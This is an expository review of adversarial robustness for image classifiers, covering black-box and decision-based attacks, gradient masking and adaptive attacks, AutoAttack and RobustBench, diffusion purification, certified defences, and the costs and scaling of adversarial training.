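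### Attacks that see only the label

An attacker who sees only the predicted label can't tell whether a small change that leaves it as "pig" has moved the image closer to being classified as "airliner". Decision-based attacks therefore start from an image that the target model already misclassifies and move it towards the original. They are minimum-norm attacks, and with more queries they usually find a smaller perturbation.

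Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, describe two of the best-known attacks. One is Boundary Attack, by Brendel and others, which moves a misclassified image along the boundary between the correct label and the wrong ones. It tries small random changes that bring the image closer to the original, and keeps those that leave it misclassified.

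HopSkipJump, by Chen and others, first finds a point on the decision boundary by binary search between the original image and the misclassified one. Ten queries narrow the location to about a thousandth of the distance between them. The attack then tries many small random changes around that point. It adds up the changes that produce a wrong label and subtracts those that produce the correct one. The result points roughly at right angles to the boundary, into the misclassified region. The attack steps in that direction and repeats the process, starting with a new binary search.

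*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that decision-based attacks need thousands of queries, compared with dozens for the best score-based ones. An operator who monitors queries may also notice thousands of near-identical images. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) combines queries with transfer to reduce the number of queries needed. It uses surrogate models to guide a ray search, which looks for the direction in which the decision boundary is nearest.

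It is less clear how much the size of newer models protects them. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models on images with geometric masks, corruptions and changes of style. On average, the attack success rate fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size and by about 3 points for each tenfold increase in training data. The larger models tended to have more training data, so the two effects overlap. The changes to the images had no norm limit and were not optimised by querying the target, so the trend may not hold for transfer attacks or for query-based attacks like Square Attack.

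### Are black-box attacks always weaker?

A white-box attacker can always ignore the gradients and run a black-box attack instead. But a particular white-box attack, such as PGD, can do worse than a black-box attack if the gradients are misleading.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 8 brightness steps before classifying the image. The gradient of the rounding is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow. Square Attack, with a budget of 8/255, moves values by 8 steps, which changes the rounded image, and then observes the effect on the scores. A transfer attack avoids the problem by taking its gradients from a surrogate without the rounding. Papernot and colleagues likewise point out that defences on the target don't affect their substitutes. Carlini and Wagner's transfer attack on defensive distillation succeeded for the same reason.

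Andriushchenko and colleagues note that gradient masking also hampers black-box attacks that estimate gradients from small differences in the model's scores, such as ZOO and NES. They report that Square Attack, which doesn't depend on such differences, outperformed gradient-based white-box attacks on some standard benchmarks.

Black-box attacks can also match gradient-based attacks when a model's gradients are informative. Krone and colleagues attacked a strongly adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model on 100 correctly classified images with a perturbation budget of 8/255. FGSM succeeded on 13% of the images, and PGD and the black-box attack RIBA on 18% each. PGD could take up to 10,000 steps, while RIBA's successful attacks needed a median of 414 queries. With only 100 images, the true rates could be several percentage points higher or lower. But RIBA needed about eight times as many queries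 as on the undefended ResNet-18 and still failed on most images, so the model's robustness doesn't seem to come only from misleading gradients.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes score-based attacks as generally stronger than decision-based ones and harder to defend against. *Random Logit Scaling* proposes making the scores less informative by multiplying the logits by a random factor, which changes the probabilities but not the top class. This can mislead Square Attack, but it doesn't affect HopSkipJump, which uses only the label, or transfer attacks that never query the target.

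## How to tell real robustness from a failed attack

Anyone can verify an adversarial example by running the model on it and checking the predicted label. But when an attack finds none, we can't tell from that result whether none exists within the perturbation budget or the attack missed it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) explains that an attacker only has to show one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound, and many published figures have been far above the true value.

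### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients point an attack in the wrong direction, or give it no direction, even though adversarial examples exist. Defensive distillation caused it by making the logits very large. A step function placed before the classifier causes it more directly.

A defence can make a network easier to fool but harder to attack with PGD. Suppose a defence turns every pixel value below 128 into 0 and every other value into 255, then passes the result to an ordinary network. A pixel at 125 becomes 0. Raising the original value by 3 brightness steps, well within a budget of 8, makes it 255 instead, a far larger change than the attacker could have made to the undefended network's input. But the gradient at 125 is zero, as with the earlier defence that rounded pixel values, so PGD doesn't change the pixel.

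Athalye and colleagues avoid this problem with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image through the real defence to get its output, but replaces the step function with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. The identity function, which returns its input unchanged, is often close enough. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but the attacker can still use it to find which pixels to push across the threshold.

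Thermometer encoding was one such defence. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to break the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Under the designers' own attack, a CIFAR-10 network with this encoding kept an accuracy of 50% at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. BPDA reduced that to 0%. Adding adversarial training raised the reported accuracy to 80%, but BPDA reduced it to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The network had trained on examples from a weak attack and couldn't withstand a stronger one.

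Randomness can also mask gradients. If a defence alters each image at random, the gradient from a single run applies to one altered version, which the defence may never produce again. Attackers can correct for this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many runs. Long computations can also mask gradients, because a gradient that passes through many repeated stages can shrink towards zero or grow uncontrollably.

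Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A much larger budget doesn't make the attack much more successful.
- An attack that may change the image by any amount still succeeds on fewer than 100% of images.

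Each of these signs means that the stronger attack is missing adversarial images that a weaker one finds, or that must exist. The paper that introduced thermometer encoding reported one of them. Adversarial images transferred from another model cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. The absence of all five signs is weaker evidence of robustness, since Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case.

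### Two rounds of broken defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly with new attacks.

One of the seven defences that relied on gradient masking, stochastic activation pruning, switches off neurons at random. Its designers had tested it only with single-step attacks. An iterative attack that averaged ten gradients at each step reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Another defence randomly resized and padded ImageNet photographs. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible", but an attack using expectation over transformation (EOT) did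 this and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%. The two defences that didn't rely on masking both used adversarial training. The better one, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget of 0.031.

Most of these failures came from testing a new defence with attacks that weren't designed for it. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is fully specified, using everything known about the defence and limited only by the threat model. If the designers then change the defence, the attack must change too.

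Researchers took up this advice, and the share of defence papers with an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry then checked whether these tests were adequate. They circumvented all thirteen of the defences they selected from recent conferences, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of a baseline model. They chose the defences before they knew the results, but they chose them to illustrate different ideas, so this isn't an estimate of how often defences fail in general.

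The attacks that broke the defences needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how their own defence differed. Some had left part of the defence, such as a preprocessing step, out of the attack. Some had run the attack for too few steps, or had followed gradients where a black-box search would have worked better.

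A subtler fault was a loss function that didn't measure whether the attack succeeded. Suppose three networks vote on whether a picture shows a pig or an airliner, and the attack tries to lower their average probability for "pig". One altered image gets probabilities of 90%, 90% and 0%, an average of 60%. Another gets 45%, 45% and 95%, an average of about 62%. The first image has the better loss, but two of the three networks still label it "pig". The second would have changed the vote to "airliner". An attack can therefore find the lowest possible average and still fail.

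### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to remove the human error by fixing every setting in advance. Their test, AutoAttack, counts an image as robust only if it survives all four of these attacks:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** is a version of PGD that sets its own step size.
- **Targeted APGD with the DLR loss** aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
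- **Targeted FAB** is a minimum-norm attack that copes with some kinds of gradient masking.
- **Square Attack**, the black-box random search, gets 5,000 queries and needs no gradients at all.

APGD starts with a step size of twice the budget, so a single update can move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size wasn't cut at the last check and the best loss hasn't improved since. After each cut, the search resumes from the best image so far. The attack therefore explores the whole allowed region early and concentrates on the most promising part later. With cross-entropy loss, it beat the best of six ordinary PGD variants on 32 of 43 models.

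The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss deals with oversized logits:

DLR = −(Zᵧ − max{Zᵢ : i ≠ y}) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

Here y is the correct class, and Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The earlier pig photograph had logits of 4, 1 and 0, so its DLR loss is −(4 − 1)/(4 − 0) = −0.75. If a defence multiplies all the logits by 100, the loss is −300/400, which is still −0.75. At that scale, the gradient of cross-entropy would be zero, as it was against defensive distillation. Multiplying the logits this way never changes the label, so a good attack shouldn't be sensitive to it.

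The table gives the robust accuracy that Croce and Hein measured for four models under each of four attacks and under all four attacks together. The third model, by Atzmon and others, has very large logits. The fourth, k-winners-take-all, was also among the thirteen defences of 2020. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the others to zero, which makes its gradients nearly useless.

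| Model | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and others, CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Mądry and others, MNIST | 89.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| Atzmon and others, CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

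The attacks fail on different models. The cross-entropy attack barely lowers the accuracy of Atzmon's model from 81.3% on clean images, and FAB fools k-winners-take-all on no images beyond those it already misclassifies. Square Attack is the weakest of the four on Mądry's CIFAR-10 model but the strongest on his MNIST model.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. It found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in every case but one, where it came within 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. Versions of AutoAttack adapted to randomised defences lowered all nine figures checked, seven of them by more than 10 points.

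### RobustBench, and the limits of a fixed test

RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* still described in July 2026 as the most widely used benchmark of its kind, runs AutoAttack on every model it lists. Croce and colleagues admit only models that generally have nonzero gradients, give the same output every time for the same image, and don't run an optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and no standard test works reliably on all of them. A defence may be missing from the leaderboard because it is hard to test, so its absence doesn't show that it is weak.

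AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for models that satisfy the rules. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack on k-winners-take-all with 30 restarts instead of one, robust accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. They then added an automatic warning for when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks have finished. They also invite outside researchers to attack the listed models, and they publish the lowest robust accuracy anyone has obtained.

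*AUTO-ART*, a review of evaluation methods (Talluri, 2026), cites a newer attack, Margin Decomposition, that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. Margin Decomposition addresses cases where one term of the loss has a much larger gradient than the other and pulls the search in a poor direction.

A deeper weakness of a fixed test is that designers know it in advance and can keep adjusting a defence, intentionally or not, until it passes. The resulting model may resist those four attacks and no others. AutoAttack also searches only for images that fool the classifier, not for ones that also evade a separate detector. Croce and Hein themselves call it a minimal test. A defence that fails it isn't robust, but one that passes still needs to be tested with an attack designed for it.

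### Purification: a recent case

Purification is meant to clean an image before it is classified. PixelDefend, one of the seven defences that relied on masking in 2018, did this with a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images. Its reported accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% under BPDA. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, revived the idea.

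The best-known version is DiffPure, from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). It adds random noise to the incoming image to drown out the attacker's change, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Too little noise leaves the adversarial change in place, and too much destroys the content of the image, according to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023). DiffPure's designers tested it with adaptive attacks and reported that it did far better than earlier defences. They reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025).

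DiffPure is random and passes each image through a long chain of computations. Both properties are known causes of gradient masking, and Kassis, Hengartner and Yu found in *DiffBreak* (2024, published at NeurIPS 2025) that earlier tests had handled both badly.

Computing the exact gradient through all the denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so some testers approximated it, and others recomputed the steps piece by piece with faulty code. In some programs, rounding could make the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Correcting the gradients alone lowered DiffPure's measured robust accuracy from 62.11% in an earlier re-evaluation to 48.05%.

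Most earlier tests had also purified each finished adversarial image only once. Suppose the defence mislabels a given image in 30% of purifications. A single test will usually count that image as robust, but an attacker who submits it ten times has a 97% chance of fooling the defence at least once. Wang, Fu and colleagues had already pointed out this risk in *DiffHammer* (2024). When Kassis and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of ten purifications failed, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 17.19% at a budget of 8/255. With a majority vote over ten purifications, its robust accuracy was 39.45%. That is no better than the 44% of Mądry's adversarially trained model from 2017, though DiffPure has higher clean accuracy and the comparison rests on only 256 test images.

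Robust accuracy fell further for a later purifier, MimicDiffusion. The MimicDiffusion paper reported robust accuracies of about 92%, but standard software had left out the part of the gradient that the attack needed. With that part restored, robust accuracy was below 5% when one failure among 128 purifications counted as a successful attack, and 26% to 28% under a majority vote.

Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, and it reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3%, even under a majority vote. This attack limits a measure of perceived similarity instead of a norm, so the result isn't comparable with the figures above. Putting an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure didn't help, and the attack left that combination with 0.78% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

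*TARO* (2026) reports that a new purifier stays substantially more robust under the smooth attack, which reduced the robustness of two standard purifiers to 0%. The paper's extra check was a weak test because it was a transfer attack, using images computed against one of those older purifiers. Given the record of earlier purifiers, independent researchers need to test the claim with an adaptive attack.

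### Can a language model write the adaptive attack?

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each has to fit its defence. An AI agent could in principle tailor each attack by reading the defence's paper and code. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench*, using both simplified defences written as course exercises and researchers' original code.

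| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

To assemble the test, Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers, picked out 211 varied defences with public code and tried to run them all, according to an earlier version of the paper (2025). Most didn't run, often because the software they depended on was out of date. That left 51 implementations from 46 papers, and the test also includes 24 exercises. Some of the defences already had published attacks, so a model might have memorised the answer, but giving an agent the attack paper barely improved its success.

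The scores date from mid-2025, and much stronger models have been released since. Between Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4, the share of real defences broken more than doubled while the exercise score barely changed, so working with messy research code seems to have been the main obstacle. Today's agents would probably break more than 37%.

### Guarantees instead of attacks

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter the label, so its claim doesn't depend on how good an attack is. The best-known method for large images is randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. A small change to the image shifts the vote only slightly, so it can't overturn a large majority. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that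 if a share p of noisy copies gets the winning label, no change with an L2 length below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, the limit is 0.58. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 budget of 0.5, which is only a third of a brightness step per colour value if spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image. The guarantee is probabilistic because the system has to estimate p from samples, and with Gaussian noise it covers only budgets measured in L2 length. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, often a very loose one, whereas attacks give an upper bound. The two bounds are occasionally close. For one MNIST model at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, Croce and Hein cite a proof that covers 93.32% of test images, and AutoAttack leaves 93.96%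 correctly labelled.

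## Adversarial training: how it works, what it achieves and what it costs

Most work on robust classifiers relies on adversarial training instead of certified defences. Adversarial training gives no proof that a classifier is robust, but it withstood the attacks of Athalye, Carlini and Wagner better than the other defences they tested.

### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image x with the highest loss that any allowed change could cause:

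choose θ to minimise the average, over all (x, y), of max{ loss(θ, x + δ, y) : δ in Δ }

Researchers call this a min-max objective because the developer minimizes the maximum loss that an attacker can cause. If the objective's value were close to zero, hardly any allowed change could fool the network on those images.

With Mądry and colleagues' settings for CIFAR-10, one training step works as follows:

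1. Draw a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Hold the weights still and run PGD on each image, with a random start, seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.
3. Hold the altered images still and compute the gradient of their loss with respect to the weights, using the original labels.
4. Move the weights a little in the direction that lowers this loss.
5. Discard the altered images. They worked against the old weights, so the attack must start afresh when the same photographs come up again.

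Step 3 ignores that the worst change to an image depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this by showing that an ordinary gradient step computed at the worst-case input also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem requires a smooth loss and an exact maximum, but a typical network's loss is not smooth and PGD only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily anyway.

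In a linear model, an attacker with an L-infinity budget of ε can lower the correct class's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A weight therefore helps only if it adds more to the score than the attacker can remove through it. Patterns that predict the label but are weaker than ε don't meet this condition, so adversarial training pushes their weights towards zero.

In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) trained a small network, ResNet-18, both ways on CIFAR-10. The table gives its accuracy under APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD.

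| L-infinity budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 94.4% | 84.6% |
| 1/255 | 49.1% | 81.1% |
| 2/255 | 4.9% | 77.7% |
| 4/255 | 0% | 68.9% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 49.1% |

Adversarial training lowered this network's accuracy on clean images by about 10 points and raised its accuracy on images attacked at the full budget of 8/255 by 49 points. If all errors are equally bad, the adversarially trained version does better overall once attackers using that budget alter more than about one image in six.

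### When the training attack is too weak

FGSM needs only one attack step per image, so training with it would take much less computation. But a network can lower its loss on FGSM's examples without becoming robust. In the earlier example with two pixel values, FGSM raised the loss by 0.6, although an allowed change could raise it by 2.6. FGSM training targets only the 0.6 increase, and the network can reduce even that by making the loss so curved that its gradient points FGSM in the wrong direction.

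Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget had no robustness to PGD and did poorly on unaltered images. At smaller budgets the loss was often close to linear, so FGSM produced nearly the same examples as PGD and was a reasonable substitute.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, made FGSM training work at 8/255 by starting the single step from a random point within the budget. Talluri lists the resulting model's robust accuracy as 43.21%, almost as high as the 44.0% that Mądry's model scores against AutoAttack. But partway through training, accuracy against PGD can suddenly collapse to almost zero while accuracy against FGSM stays high. Wong and his co-authors called this catastrophic overfitting. To guard against it, they tested the network with PGD during training and stopped when its accuracy dropped.

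Training against attacks with many steps can cause a similar problem. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested two CIFAR-10 networks trained to withstand changes to a few pixels. The gradient attack used in their training failed on 75% to 84% of images, but a random search that ignores gradients failed on only 35% to 61%. Part of the networks' apparent robustness therefore came from making the gradient attack less effective at finding changes that fool them.

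### When training goes on too long

A network can also overfit to its training images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, shows this for a ResNet-18 trained with 10-step PGD. The network's robust accuracy on test images peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, and then falls substantially as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter described this robust overfitting in 2020 and found that stopping at the peak improved robust accuracy about as much as almost every more elaborate training method published since Mądry's.

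Robustness carries over to new images much less well than ordinary accuracy does. Amini and colleagues measured both for RaWideResNet, one of the strongest CIFAR-10 networks of 2023. On unaltered images, the network labelled 99.2% of the training set and 93.3% of the test set correctly. Under attack, the figures were 93.4% and 73.9%, a gap of almost 20 points.

To stop early, a developer needs to know when robust accuracy has peaked. In one leading method from 2023, researchers set aside 1,024 training images, attacked them after every pass through the data and kept the best-performing version of the network. Softer labels can also help. According to work that Gonçalves and colleagues cite, training a network to be 100% confident in the correct class, even for altered images, often leads to robust overfitting. More data has been the most effective remedy.

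### TRADES and its weight

TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and others introduced in 2019, separates accuracy from stability. With F(x) for the network's probabilities on the unaltered image and x′ for an altered one, its loss is:

cross-entropy(F(x), y) + β · max KL( F(x) ‖ F(x′) )

The first term rewards the correct label on the unaltered image. The second penalises the largest shift in the network's probabilities that an allowed change can cause. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

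KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Suppose the network gives the unaltered pig photograph probabilities of 93.6% for pig, 4.7% for airliner and 1.7% for cat, and the attack changes them to 50%, 40% and 10%, leaving the label as "pig". The first term is 0.07 and the divergence is 0.46, so the total loss is 0.53 with β = 1 and about 2.35 with β = 5. A higher β makes training put more weight on reducing the shift in probabilities.

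When β is 0, this is ordinary training. When β is very large, the network can keep the loss low by giving nearly the same probabilities to every image, which is stable but useless. Raising β should therefore trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy, but that doesn't always happen. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, tried five values on a vision transformer for CIFAR-10:

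| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.2% | 71.2% |
| 3 | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| 4 | 94.1% | 71.1% |
| 5 | 93.4% | 71.0% |
| 6 | 93.1% | 70.7% |

This network lost accuracy of both kinds when β was 3 or higher. Earlier work had found β = 5 best for convolutional networks, so developers have to tune β for each design.

### From 46% to 75% on CIFAR-10

The table shows the main advances on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The first robust accuracy was measured against 20-step PGD, and the others against AutoAttack.

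| Year | Network and main change | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | wide ResNet, PGD training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16, better synthetic images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2023 | RaWideResNet, modified architecture | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16, more data and computing | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2024 | the same network with MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| 2025 | ViT-L/2, a vision transformer | 95.8% | 75.0% |

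Much of the difference came from synthetic images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, but a diffusion model trained on them can generate millions more. Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images in training and tested the resulting networks with 40-step PGD. Their transformer's clean accuracy rose from 77.2% with real images only to 94.4% with 90% generated images, and its robust accuracy rose from 56.9% to 73.8%. Transformers need more data than convolutional networks, so the gain is probably larger than it would be for a WideResNet. With this much data, Wu and colleagues also skipped early stopping and used the final version of each network.

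Small networks trained without such data have improved much less. In 2026, Gonçalves and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 44.28% for a ResNet-18 with standard PGD training and 47.28% with their own module added. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists 50.09% for a 2020 method and 49.40% for a 2023 method on a similar network.

The highest figure, 75.28%, needs some caution because it comes from MeanSparse, a modification that Amini and colleagues make after adversarial training. Before each activation function, MeanSparse replaces values close to their usual average with the average itself. If a value averages 0.40 and the threshold is 0.05, 0.43 becomes 0.40, while 0.47 stays unchanged. This removes small variations that an attacker could exploit but the classifier hardly uses. It also makes the gradient zero wherever it removes a variation, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this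 masks gradients.

They ran two further tests, both on the small ResNet-18, not the record model. Under Square Attack, which needs no gradients, MeanSparse raised robust accuracy from 57.4% to 60.3%. That suggests a real effect, but Square Attack is much weaker on this network than APGD, so the result is weak evidence about the worst case. Their adaptive attack penalises changes that MeanSparse would remove. It left 53.6% of images correctly labelled, while the ordinary APGD attack left 50.4%, so the adaptive attack was weaker. An attack that replaces the flat parts with a smooth approximation, as BPDA does, would be a better test. Until someone runs one on the record model, the safer figure is the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues reported for the same network without MeanSparse.

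The 2025 transformer doesn't raise this concern and has a higher clean accuracy than the other models in the table. Wu and colleagues used both a larger network and longer training. A smaller transformer reached 71.31%. Making it larger added 0.9 points, and training it three times as long added 1.2. The larger network with five times as much training reached 74.97%. But MeanSparse still led the list in July 2026, when *VanillaBench* found no model on RobustBench newer than 2024.

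### ImageNet

At the usual L-infinity budget for ImageNet, a large transformer in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reached 47.60% robust accuracy. Singh, Croce and Hein found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) that small design changes matter, especially replacing a transformer's first layer, which cuts the image into separate patches, with a few convolutional layers. In July 2026, the best ImageNet model on RobustBench was a transformer with MeanSparse, which raised its robust accuracy from 59.56% to 62.12%.

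In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reported considerably better results for a model that isn't at the top of the leaderboard. Its robust accuracy was 71.0% and its clean accuracy was 83.9%. Training used 5.12 billion image samples, mostly from a very large web collection. To reduce the computation, they shrank the images to 84 × 84, about a seventh of the usual number of pixels, and used only two or three attack steps. They then trained the network on far fewer full-sized images.

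### What the scaling laws predict

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more computing could take this approach on CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They also varied the quality of the images, which they measured by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images. Its values ranged from 35.5 for the worst set to 1.65 for the best. More than 200 training runs fitted a formula of this form:

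loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. A, α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the weight in TRADES. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the amount of data grows. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited network size and unlimited data. Better images lower both B and E.

The formula also shows how to divide computing between network size and dataset size. With good synthetic images, the two should grow at about the same rate, so with 100 times as much computing, the network should be about 9 times as large and the dataset about 11 times as large. By this standard, the record model of early 2023 was too large for its dataset. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same amount of computing, reached 71.59%, while the older model, with 267 million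 weights, reached 70.69%.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with an unlimited supply of perfect training images, partly because some attacks change what people see in the image. They put human performance at about the same level and estimate that matching it would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips.

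Their record run used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extrapolates almost a billionfold from one family of networks with one training method. A small error in the fitted exponents would change it enormously. The estimate is good evidence that making WideResNets bigger won't solve the problem, but it doesn't establish a limit for other designs.

### The cost in computing

One ordinary training step costs about as much as running the network forwards three times: once to get the output and about twice more to compute the gradient for the weights. Bartoldson and colleagues count 27 forward runs for a TRADES step with ten attack steps:

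- 20 for the ten attack steps, each of which takes one run forwards and one run's worth of gradient computation for the image
- 1 for the probabilities on the unaltered image, which the attack needs for comparison
- 2 to compute the loss on the unaltered and altered images
- 4 for the gradient with respect to the weights, over both images

Each step therefore takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. By the same count, standard adversarial training with seven PGD steps takes the equivalent of 17 forward runs, almost six times as much as ordinary training, and FGSM training takes the equivalent of 5.

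The computing needed for adversarial training is manageable for small networks. Amini and colleagues took about six hours to train each ResNet-18 on one A100 graphics processor. Larger networks can need far more, even for small images. At the speed Wu and colleagues report, their best transformer would have taken about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's AI chips, if each of its 10,000 training passes covered 50,000 images.

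### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models rarely report how accurate the same network would be with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* collected these figures for the 186 robust models on RobustBench. It found an ordinarily trained model with the same architecture for 90 of them and one with a similar architecture for another 94.

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to same or similar architecture | Gap to same architecture only |
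|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points (10 models) |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points (30 models) |

Only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, by 0.4 points each. However, the averages include many old models, and the most robust CIFAR-10 models lose less accuracy. For WideResNet-28-10, *VanillaBench* gives an ordinary accuracy of 96.0%, and Wu and colleagues list 92.4% for a strong adversarially trained version from 2023. The gap of 3.6 points is less than half the 7.9 points that Mądry's network lost in 2017. Even so, the adversarially trained network misclassifies 7.6% of unaltered images, compared with 4.0% for the ordinary one.

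These comparisons are imperfect because the ordinary accuracies come from various papers with different training methods, and many of the robust models used synthetic or other extra data that the matched ordinary models may not have had. With equal data, the loss of accuracy from adversarial training could therefore be larger.

The accuracy gap is larger for developers who can choose any architecture. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 12 points above the average robust model in the L-infinity list. On ImageNet, the difference is almost 18 points.

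### Is the accuracy cost inherent?

Tsipras, Santurkar and others argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, and they proved it for an artificial task. Each example has the label +1 or −1. One strong input equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. There are also many weak inputs, each of which is random noise with its mean shifted by a small amount η towards the label. A single weak input is a poor predictor, but together they can predict the label more than 99% of the time.

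Suppose an attacker may change every input by 2η. The attacker can then move the average of the weak inputs from +η to −η, so that they look exactly as they would for the opposite label. The strong input hardly changes, so a classifier that uses only this input is 95% accurate with or without an attack. To do better on unaltered examples, a classifier must rely on the weak inputs when they contradict the strong one, and the attacker can create this contradiction whenever they like.

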